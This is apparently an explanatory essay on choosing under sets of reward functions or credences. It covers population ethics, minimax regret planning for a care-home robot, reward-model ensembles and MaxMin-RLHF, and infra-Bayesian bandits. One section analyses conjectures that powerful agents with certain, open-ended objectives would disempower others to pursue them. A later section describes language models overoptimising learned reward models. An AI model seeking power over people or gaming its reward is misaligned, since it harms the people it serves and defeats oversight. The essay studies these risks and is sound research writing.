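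Giving the total view no credence may not prevent this. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view when the population that our choices don't affect is large enough. Adding one person with welfare w to N people whose average welfare is a changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). This change is positive exactly when w is above a, so a acts as the critical level.

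Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take their results as a reason to reject expected value for moral uncertainty. They are most sympathetic to this response when a tiny credence commits the agent to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. They compare that case to a mugger who promises so much utility that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over a wallet.

A credal set doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. If the credences in the total view run from 1% to 60%, every member favours adding the person once N exceeds 9,800. The disagreement lasts only if the credences include zero or come arbitrarily close to it, or if the agent holds the two views as value functions with no credences attached. Greaves and Ord set incomplete rankings aside, so their result doesn't cover this last agent. But that agent can't rank a million people at 100 against ten billion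 people at 99, because the average view favours the million and the total view favours the ten billion. Arrhenius, following the philosopher John Broome, calls incomparability "greedy" when it spreads beyond its intuitive limits.

### Accepting a condition, or acting without a ranking

Many philosophers would respond to the theorem by accepting an unwelcome conclusion, and several defend the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies that with so much uncertainty, and no political agreement on which condition to drop, it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion wouldn't remove the difficulty. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid it with a weaker condition and proves another impossibility. Thomas later found a mistake in that proof, but a slightly weaker version of the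 result survives.

Eckersley's reply is stronger against a designer than against a philosopher. A philosopher who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion is making a claim about value, and other people's disagreement doesn't show that the claim is false. But a hospital system that follows the claim imposes it on patients who reject it. Eckersley admits that a system with uncertain objectives will also sometimes break each condition, but he thinks this is better because it doesn't systematically favour some objectives over others. Patients might still reasonably prefer one rule that they can learn and contest.

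The other main objection is that a partial ranking gives no guidance when it matters. It gives none between Few and Threes, though it did exclude the other two worlds. Eckersley lists six fallback actions for undecided cases and says that none is ideal. An agent could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search harder for a clearly preferable action, treat the undecided options as equally good or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie.

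Some of these responses have weaknesses. Doing nothing also affects who will exist, so it may be one of the undecided options. A supervisor may be just as uncertain, and Eckersley notes that people often overlook ethical principles and can make chains of decisions with bad results. Research can't help if no evidence distinguishes the theories. Treating the options as equally good is the riskiest response, because an agent could then swap Threes for Few and Few for Mixed, although Mixed is worse than Threes on both views. Searching harder for a better plan avoids this problem and sometimes works, since one may exist that raises both total and average welfare.

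### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley ends with two conjectures that link certainty about objectives to the danger that powerful agents pose. They build on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. He reasons that an agent with one specific objective can expect others to work against it, and so may have reason to remove their ability to do so. An agent unsure of what is right should be more willing to tolerate opponents. He sees the same pattern in totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty.

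Eckersley's "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases if their objectives are certain, open-ended and always favour more. His "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Both are unproven. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes many ways to resist the argument that artificial agents will seek power and disempower humanity. One of the questions that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still lists for formal investigation is when disempowering others is a useful means to most goals.

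The second conjecture also has a problem. An agent that maximises expected reward and learns nothing more about the reward acts as if it were certain of the mean reward function. If that mean is open-ended in the way the first conjecture requires, the first conjecture implies that the uncertain agent will also disempower others. So the two conjectures conflict unless "uncertain objectives" excludes this kind of agent.

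That argument doesn't cover an agent with an unweighted set, but if power helps under every reward function in the set, they will all favor seeking it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous between agents that want different things, in which case seeking it means taking some from others. Adding a reward function that values other people's freedom for its own sake would break the agreement, but E-admissibility would then permit the agent to leave people alone without requiring it to.

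An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a clearer reason to protect people when they can tell it something about that objective, because disabling them would destroy the information. It loses this reason when no answer they could give would favor one hypothesis about the objective over another.

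## Planning when the reward function is known only to lie in a set

Eckersley's agent chose among four worlds, and the council chose among four plans. A robot working a whole shift makes a series of choices, each affecting which choices it faces next, so it has to compare complete courses of action. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which specifies the states the robot can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, which has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step.

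A robot in a care home starts its shift in the lounge. Each hour it can talk to the residents, tidy the lounge while half listening to them, or leave for the kitchen, where it will clean until the shift ends. After every hour there is a 10% chance that its battery dies and the shift ends, so the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the shift lasts ten hours on average. The staff agree that an hour of cleaning is worth 4 points, but they agree only that an hour of talking is worth u points, where u is anywhere from 0 to 10. An hour of tidying is worth 40% of an hour of talking plus 40% of an hour of cleaning. Leaving also takes an hour, and the robot talks to people on its way out.

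| Policy | Hours talking | Hours tidying | Hours cleaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and talk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10u |
| Stay and tidy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 + 4u |
| Leave for the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 + u |

The hours are visit frequencies, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. They correspond to the weights in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, so if f lists a policy's visit frequencies and r lists the rewards, the policy's value is r · f.

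### Regret for a whole policy

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) studies this problem when the reward function is known only to satisfy a list of linear constraints, such as 0 ≤ u ≤ 10. The constraints might come from an expert's estimates, answers to questions or watching what somebody does. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form a convex set, R.

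They chose minimax regret, the rule that picked the small houses for the council. For policies the definition has three layers. The pairwise maximum regret of f against a rival g is the most that g could gain over f under any reward function in R. The maximum regret of f is its worst pairwise figure over all rivals, and the minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

PMR(f, g) = max over r in R of (r · g − r · f)

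MR(f) = max over g of PMR(f, g)

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

Staying to talk has a maximum regret of 36. It is worth 36 − 9u less than leaving, a gap of 36 if company is worthless (u = 0), and at most 16 less than tidying. Leaving has a maximum regret of 54, because at u = 10 talking is worth 100 and leaving is worth only 46. Tidying has a maximum regret of 44.

When there are many states, there are too many policies to list, so Regan and Boutilier alternate between two calculations. The first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy. The second searches all of R for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the maximum from the first calculation, they add the pair to the list and repeat both calculations.

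| Round | Planner's policy | Regret against the list so far | Adversary's worst threat | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay and talk | 0 | u = 0, rival leaves | 36 |
| 2 | Leave for the kitchen | 0 | u = 10, rival stays and talks | 54 |
| 3 | Stay with probability 0.6, leave with 0.4 | 21.6 | Either of the two above | 21.6 |

In the third round the two figures are equal, so the search stops. The mixed policy talks for 6.4 hours on average and cleans for 3.6, and its value is 14.4 + 6.4u. At u = 0 it falls 21.6 short of leaving, and at u = 10 it falls 21.6 short of staying. Whatever u is, no policy beats it by more than 21.6.

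Planners usually work backwards from the last step, solving each stage in turn. Regan and Boutilier reject this method for regret because it would let the adversary choose a new reward function at every stage. Such an adversary could make company worthless during the hours the robot talks and precious during the hours it cleans, causing far more regret than an adversary who has to pick a single u.

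### Tossing a coin or dividing the day

The robot can reach those 6.4 hours by tossing a weighted coin once at the start of the shift and acting on the result. It can also leave the lounge with probability 1/16 at each hour, which produces the same visit frequencies. A deterministic timetable that sends it to the kitchen after ten hours gives 6.5 hours of talking, with a maximum regret of about 22.

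The three plans are nearly equivalent formally, but they divide the day differently. If the robot tosses the coin at the start, it reaches the kitchen only on days when the residents have had a single hour of company. Under the other two plans, it talks for longer on the days when it reaches the kitchen, averaging 6.4 hours beforehand with the hourly rule and ten with the timetable. The objection to a judge who tosses a coin between mercy and desert has less force when an agent can divide its time like this. A value linear in visit frequencies doesn't capture this difference between the plans.

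Tossing the coin also works badly if the robot replans every hour. A robot still in the lounge after an hour faces the same problem it started with, so it tosses the coin again. It leaves with probability 0.4 every hour and talks for only about 2.2 hours on average, and its maximum regret rises from 21.6 to about 47. Like the mayor with her two reforms, it does worse by making each choice separately, even though its set of reward functions never changed. The rule of leaving with probability 1/16 avoids this problem because the robot can follow it without remembering anything.

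Rules of that kind, which depend on neither the time nor the past, are called stationary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when the transition probabilities are known and the rewards lie in a compact set (bounded and including its edge), some stationary policy is optimal. The proof uses the fact that the return is linear in the reward. In one of the paper's examples, an optimal policy randomises half and half. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities is harder to handle. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that an agent generally has to randomise to hedge, and also has to remember its history when the uncertainties depend on one another. Memory probably matters here because a robot unsure whether a door sticks can learn by trying it, whereas an hour of talking doesn't reveal u.

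### Policies that are best for some reward function

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. This is E-admissibility with policies as the options. Staying to talk is optimal when u is at least 4, and leaving is optimal when u is at most 4. Tidying is never optimal. It comes closest at u = 4, where it is worth 32 and the other two are each worth 40.

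The word "nondominated" is a little misleading. Neither staying nor leaving beats tidying for every u, because tidying is better than staying when u is below 2.67 and better than leaving when u is above 6.67. Among the three pure policies, maximality would therefore keep tidying, as it kept the council's plan C. But the robot can also randomise, and an even mixture of staying and leaving is worth 18 + 5.5u, which beats tidying for every u. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same result here because a planner that may randomise can always choose any lottery over its policies.

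The minimax regret policy is also E-admissible here. The adversary's best strategy is to play u = 0 with probability 0.6 and u = 10 with probability 0.4, which has a mean of 4, and the 60–40 mixture is one of the many policies that are optimal at u = 4. The same argument works whenever R is convex. By the minimax theorem, the planner's policy is a best reply to some random choice of reward function, so it is optimal for the mean of that choice, which is also in R. If R held only the two functions u = 0 and u = 10, the minimax regret policy would be the same, but it would not be E-admissible.

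### What makes the problem hard

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every case in polynomial time. The adversary's search is the bottleneck. In the 2009 method, it needs one yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and exact solution was feasible only for small problems. Allowing fractional values for these variables made the search much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. However, the faster search can miss the worst case, so the regret it reports may be too low and is not a guaranteed upper bound.

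Nondominated policies help because the adversary's rival policy is always one of them. Once an algorithm has the full list, it can find the rival and reward function that cause the most regret by solving one small linear program per policy. On small random problems, this took about a tenth of the time of the 2009 method. Regan and Boutilier build the list by changing a known policy at one state and checking whether any reward function in R makes the changed policy better than every policy on the list. If so, they add the best policy for that reward function.

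The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many parameters of the reward function are unknown. With two unknowns, the average number of these policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 when Regan and Boutilier increased the number of states from 4 to 64. With 64 states throughout, it rose from about 2 with two unknowns to 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. Computing the policies for eight unknowns took more than 22 hours.

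A shorter list of policies is often enough. If, for every reward function in R, the list contains a policy within ε of optimal, the resulting policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the minimum.

Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to list the nondominated policies. They divide R into regions, with one nondominated policy optimal throughout each. Their program solves the problem for one reward function, finds the boundaries of the region around it, then crosses each boundary and solves again. For the robot, it might start at u = 7 and find that talking is best. That region has a boundary at u = 4, so the program tries a value just below 4, finds that leaving is best, and stops because there are no further boundaries inside the range.

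The running time is proportional to the number of regions. On problems with 64 states, 5 actions and four unknowns, which had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average, an approximate version of this method got within 1% of the true minimax regret in 32.5 seconds. The approximate version of Regan and Boutilier's program had not reached that accuracy after 20 minutes. The hardness result still applies to both methods, since the number of policies to list can grow exponentially with the number of states.

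### Asking only what matters

Regan and Boutilier wanted minimax regret mainly as a guide to asking questions. Their questions have the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's remaining range, so every answer halves that range. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other, the current solution strategy, multiplies the width of each range by how often the planner's policy or the adversary's rival policy visits that state, whichever is more often, and picks the reward with the largest product. It therefore doesn't ask about states that neither policy visits.

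The first test used 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The experimenters drew a true reward function for each process and used it to answer the questions. They paired each questioning strategy with policies chosen by minimax regret and with policies chosen by Γ-maximin, which engineers call maximin.

Minimax regret with the current solution strategy did best. It brought maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per unknown, and its policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50. Because its questions were better, it also achieved higher worst-case values than the pairings that maximised the worst case, except at the very start. It asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. When the questioning ended, it had found the best policies, but the ranges still had 67.8% of their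 original total width, compared with 15.6% for the strategy that asked about the widest range.

In a second test, a program divided computing capacity between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. With Γ-maximin policies, questions chosen by the same strategy covered 68% of the pairs.

In the care home example, if the staff can say whether an hour of company is worth at least 4 points, the robot can identify the best policy, even though u may still be anywhere in a range of four or six points. Under the midpoint rule, the robot asks about 5 instead. A "yes" also identifies the best policy, but a "no" leaves u between 0 and 5, with a minimax regret of 7.2.

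Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, applied the method to a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. The model has twelve unknown numbers, which set the value of finishing, of making progress, of delay and of each prompt. The program kept a short list of nondominated policies, under 5% of the total, and used the ten seconds it allowed for each answer to drop policies that the answers had ruled out and add better ones. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, and about 12 were enough to cut the bound on regret to 20% of its starting value. With a fixed list, it took almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and the bound stalled at about 18% after roughly 40. It stalled because the program adds the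 error that missing policies could cause to the regret it computes, and no answer could remove that error.

In the random problems and the server problem, the answerer knew the true reward function. People find it harder to put numbers on what they want. Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each question into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that the order of the rewards is known, and ask a tutor to compare sequences of rewards. The answers again restrict the reward function to a convex set.

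### When nobody can answer

Suppose the staff can say only that company is worth less than 5 points an hour, either because two hypotheses about the residents predict the same answers or because the staff have no settled view. The program can ask more questions, but the bound on regret will stay at 7.2. The robot should stay in the lounge with probability 0.2 and otherwise leave, and no policy can beat this one by more than 7.2 for any value u from 0 to 5. The bound would fail only if the right value lay outside that range.

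A settled bound is the most the staff can lose because of their remaining uncertainty about u. If 7.2 points is too little to matter, they can stop worrying about u. If it is too much, more questions of the same kind won't help, and they need another sort of evidence, a different set of tasks for the robot, or a decision of their own about how much company should count. When there is no fact about u, there is no true loss for the bound to limit. It then means that the shortfall is at most 7.2 points by any permissible weighting of company.

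The 2009 method would spoil this in one respect, because Regan and Boutilier suggest treating the answer "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is close to the number in the question. That is reasonable for someone who finds the two sides equal. But suppose the staff are unsure whether company is worth at least 5 because they would accept any value from 3 to 7. The program would set u to about 5, have the robot talk all day and report a regret of nearly zero, although the true maximum regret is 9. If the program kept the range from 3 to 7, the robot would talk for 7.75 hours and the program would report the correct bound, 6.75. The program needs a separate answer for "neither" that leaves the range unchanged.

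### A Bayesian planner on the same shift

A planner with a single prior over u needs only the prior's mean, by the theorem of Ramachandran and Amir. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 10, the mean is 5, so the robot stays and talks all shift, with an expected value of 50. Under the same prior, the 60–40 mixture chosen by minimax regret has an expected value of 46.4, which is 3.6 points lower, but it reduces the largest possible loss from 36 to 21.6.

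A small change in the prior can change how the robot spends its whole shift. The Bayesian robot talks for ten hours if the prior mean is 4.1 and for one hour if it is 3.9. At exactly 4 it is indifferent between staying, leaving and every mixture of the two, so the prior gives no reason to choose 60–40. The 3.6 points are a real loss if the staff have evidence that u averages 5 in homes like this one, but not if somebody chose the even spread because it looked neutral.

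Still, the comparison is closer than the worst cases suggest. A Bayesian planner can also compute the maximum regret of its own policy from the range its prior covers. After the staff say that u is below 5, a Bayesian planner with an even prior sends the robot to the kitchen. This policy's maximum regret is 9, which is 1.8 more than the minimax policy's, but its expected value is 2.7 points higher. The Bayesian planner also chose the better first question. Under the even prior, asking about 5 raises the expected value from 50 to 56.75, while asking about 4 raises it to 57.2, the most that any information about u could achieve. A regret planner that chose the question with the smallest remaining regret would also ask about 4, so the midpoint rule caused the worse choice.

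When a robot will learn nothing more about its reward function, a Bayesian planner can average the rewards under its prior and solve one ordinary decision process, which takes polynomial time. The minimax regret problem is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier's claim that minimax regret is often easier to compute than the best policy under a prior is therefore hard to accept for such a robot.

Recent work aims for simpler solutions instead. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards, and uses small sets of deterministic policies. In the care home, two such policies are enough to build the exact solution.

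### When the set comes from demonstrations

The linear constraints can also come from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and then trains an agent to maximise it. It usually picks one function, even though many would fit the demonstrations. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, instead keep a set of reward functions under which the demonstrations score well, and train the agent to minimise its maximum regret over that set.

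Their small example has one real choice, at the first state. The task is to visit two particular states, each with probability at least one half, within five steps. A policy succeeds only if it takes the second action with probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Each candidate reward function is a weighted average of a reward for visiting one of these states and a reward for visiting the other. The standard method puts all the weight on the first reward. The agent it trains always takes the second action, reaches the other state less than a quarter of the time and fails. The minimax regret policy succeeds if the set is wide enough to also include functions that fit the demonstrations less well.

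*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) gives a condition under which this kind of reasoning is safe. Zhou and Li call a reward function aligned with a task if every acceptable policy scores higher on it than every unacceptable one. Suppose the set contains an aligned function and there are 50 acceptable policies. Under that function, at least 50 policies score higher than any unacceptable policy. So if, under each function in the set, fewer than 50 policies do at least as well as the agent's, counting its own, the agent's policy must be acceptable. Zhou and Li also report that their method outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the agent had to work in a new environment.

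The method's success depends on how wide the set is. They admit a reward function if at most k policies score as well on it as the expert. If k is too small, the set may leave out every aligned function. If there is no limit, the set contains every possible reward function, and no policy does well on all of them. They propose starting with a small k and adjusting it according to the training results, which requires someone who can recognise when the agent has failed. In the care home, this person would have to tell at the end of a shift whether the residents had had enough company, and anyone who could do that could probably have narrowed the range for u beforehand.

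## Training systems to maximise the worst case over several reward functions

Nobody can describe a good answer from a language model with a range for one number, as the care home staff could describe their uncertainty, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people will like. If they train several such models, they have a set of reward functions. They can then apply Γ-maximin, the rule that selects the option with the highest lower expectation, by adjusting the language model until its lowest average score across the set is as high as possible.

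### Learning a reward function from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a number r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change how well the model fits the choices.

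The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answers differ. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, so its score keeps rising while people like its answers less. This is known as overoptimisation.

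### Several models trained on the same comparisons

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to limit this with a set of five reward models. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores for each answer by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, an agent with a sharp prior of one fifth on each model would train on the mean, so the experiment compares using a sharp prior with using a set of reward functions.

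Coste and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the ground truth. The learned reward models were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main runs. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also flipped 25% of the large model's choices, because human annotators disagree with one another at least that often.

The first test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. With clean data, all three combinations improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With flipped choices, the improvement reached about 75%, but selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation, while selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not.

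The second test trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters using PPO, the standard algorithm, which changes the model in small steps. Training on the lowest score or with the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, removing it took a weight of 0.2, and performance dropped significantly.

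Taking the lowest score helps because an answer that one model overrates gains nothing unless all five overrate it. If the five errors were independent and equally spread, the lowest score would lie on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule acts as a penalty on disagreement. It doesn't protect against errors that all five models share, and errors that come from the data are likely to be shared. Coste and colleagues also warn that the rule can reduce performance by being too cautious.

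According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with several output layers performs as well as a full set of separate reward models and needs less time and memory.

### One model for each group

Disagreement can also come from the annotators. Suppose 80% of them pick a long answer over a short one nine times in ten, and the other 20% pick it one time in ten. Together they pick it 74% of the time, so a single reward model fitted to all their choices would score the long answer about one point higher, although the smaller group's choices imply a score more than two points lower.

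Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a language model trained on a single reward serves a group less well than a model trained for that group alone. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result. However, when groups want different things, no single model can be ideal for all of them, including the one their own method trains.

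The method first sorts the annotators into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each person to the model that makes her choices most probable, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then looks for the language model π that solves

max over π of [ min over groups u of E(r_u) − β · KL(π, original model) ],

where E(r_u) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to π's answers. At each step the program finds the group with the lowest average and makes one PPO update that raises that group's reward. It then checks again which group is lowest.

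### Three answers and two groups

Take a prompt with three possible answers, and ignore the KL penalty.

| Answer | Group 1, 80% of users | Group 2, 20% of users | Average by group size | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Short | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 2 |

A model trained on the average always gives the long answer, and group 2 gets nothing. Always giving the medium answer guarantees both groups a reward of at least 5. Giving the medium answer six times in seven and the short one otherwise raises that guarantee to about 5.43, the maximin value, which both groups receive. The program approaches this mix by adjusting back and forth. When all the answers are medium, group 2 has the lower reward, so the next update adds short answers. Once more than one answer in seven is short, group 1 has the lower reward, so the next update removes some of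 them.

The same mixture is optimal for a weighted sum that puts 3/7 on group 1 and 4/7 on group 2, because the medium and short answers then both score 5.43 and the long one scores 4.29. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF extends weighted-sum training in general, with the weights set by a minimisation. Here the minimisation gives more than half the weight to group 2, which makes up a fifth of the users. *MPO* also reports that competing objectives make the training unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step instead.

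Coste and colleagues' rule instead takes the lowest score for each answer separately, so on this prompt it would always give the medium answer and guarantee a score of only 5. The lowest score can come from a different reward function for each answer, much as if an adversary could choose a new reward function at every stage of a plan, which Regan and Boutilier refused to allow.

Maximin also depends on where each group's zero lies, as it did for the council, and comparisons can't determine which zero is right. If all of group 2's scores were 10 points higher, the long answer would be worth 10 to both groups. Maximin training would then always give the long answer, leaving the minority with no protection. Minimax regret would give the medium answer eight times in nine and the long one otherwise, wherever the zeros lie. But its choice depends on the units of each group's scores, which reflect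 how consistently the group chooses.

### Results with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted.

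The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the untrained one according to each group's preferences.

| Training | Pair 1, A / B | Pair 2, A / B | Pair 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
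| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten As to each B | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With ten As to each B, the single reward model for the first pair predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. The damage to the minority appears in every pair. The evidence for maximin is weaker. Its two reward models learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its lead is only one to eight points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so the standard error of each figure is about seven points. The experimenters also gave the program the number of groups.

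### Uncertainty or compromise

Annotators agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues simulated the disagreement as random error, while Chakraborty and colleagues attributed it to differences between groups of annotators. If the annotators do form two groups, five reward models trained on everyone's choices will all converge on the pooled 74% as the data grow, so they will agree closely on a question that divides the annotators. With one model per group, more data will make the disagreement clearer.

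The set of five therefore represents factual uncertainty about what the judges would say about an answer, which more data can remove. It represents that uncertainty incompletely, because it omits every error the models share. It also wouldn't represent irreducible uncertainty. In the television example, every reward model trained on the woman's answers would learn to predict "yes" to another episode, and disagreement among the models would not show whether she valued the episode or found it hard to refuse.

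The set with one reward model per group need not represent uncertainty, because a developer who knew exactly what each group wanted would still have the same set. Chakraborty and colleagues justify the minimum by an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. That is a reason to compromise between groups, and a developer may reasonably accept it. If the developer were uncertain which group a particular user belonged to, the trained model could ask her. If the developer were uncertain which group was right, the set would have to include views that no group of annotators holds, and fairness between people would be no reason to maximise the worst case.

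### Agents that learn a credal set

A learner can combine a set with evidence more successfully when the uncertainty is about the world. In the standard model, the multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and observes the results. Each arm usually has one fixed but unknown distribution of results. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set, from which an adversary may pick any distribution in each round.

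In one of Kosoy's examples, a program sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The program can learn the total but never learns to predict the split.

Regret therefore needs a modest benchmark. Let h(x) be the true credal set of arm x. After N rounds,

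regret = N · max over x of [ min over P in h(x) of E_P(reward) ] − expected total reward,

with the adversary choosing as badly as it can. Suppose the best setting of the lights guarantees 6 points a day however the trips divide. The benchmark after 100 days is 600, even if somebody who foresaw each day's traffic could have earned 900.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis about the credal sets that fits the average outcomes so far. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the arm that earns that guarantee until the results rule out enough hypotheses. It therefore assumes the best case for what it can learn and the worst case for the rest. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

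Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when a computer can learn to maximise the worst case in reasonable time. They find a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T after T rounds, provided that the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the rewards and constraints are linear. Their simpler version plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds and has regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the simpler version has regret of 10,000 and the first learner has regret of 1,000. The first learner keeps an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it treats as possible, and leaves an arm as soon as the outcomes stray too far from that ellipsoid.

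Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the set of outcomes be a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results, which is the natural way to describe, say, which symptoms a patient will have. Finding the arm with the best worst case is then hard even if the learner already knows the true credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding that arm is easy but learning is still hard.

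### An agent that allows for what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with the pseudonymous Diffractor, also uses lower expectations but changes how an agent updates. When an observation rules out some possibilities, conditionalisation discards them, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the value its plan would have earned in them under each member of its set.

This removes the trouble with Jack's coin. In that example, a bet was worth 0.1 to every member, but a Γ-maximin agent refused it after seeing either side of the coin. Suppose "X" comes up and the agent had also planned to bet after "not-X". For a member with credence x in X, that planned bet was worth 0.55 − x. Betting now adds x − 0.45, for a total of 0.1 under every member. Refusing leaves 0.55 − x, which can be as low as −0.25. The agent therefore bets, and has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the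 coin.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple bandits. In their main experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the Bayesian agents it is compared with start from a prior probability and choose the arm with the highest expected value.

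| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The set protects the agent from a badly wrong prior but loses it a lot of reward when the world is mostly safe. The regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and 100 pulls per run. With those figures, one arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull than the other in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which and ignores what it might learn would therefore avoid that arm if its credence in a risky world were above 4%. In a mostly safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian whose prior on a risky world is too high, losing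 0.4 on 99 of its 100 pulls.

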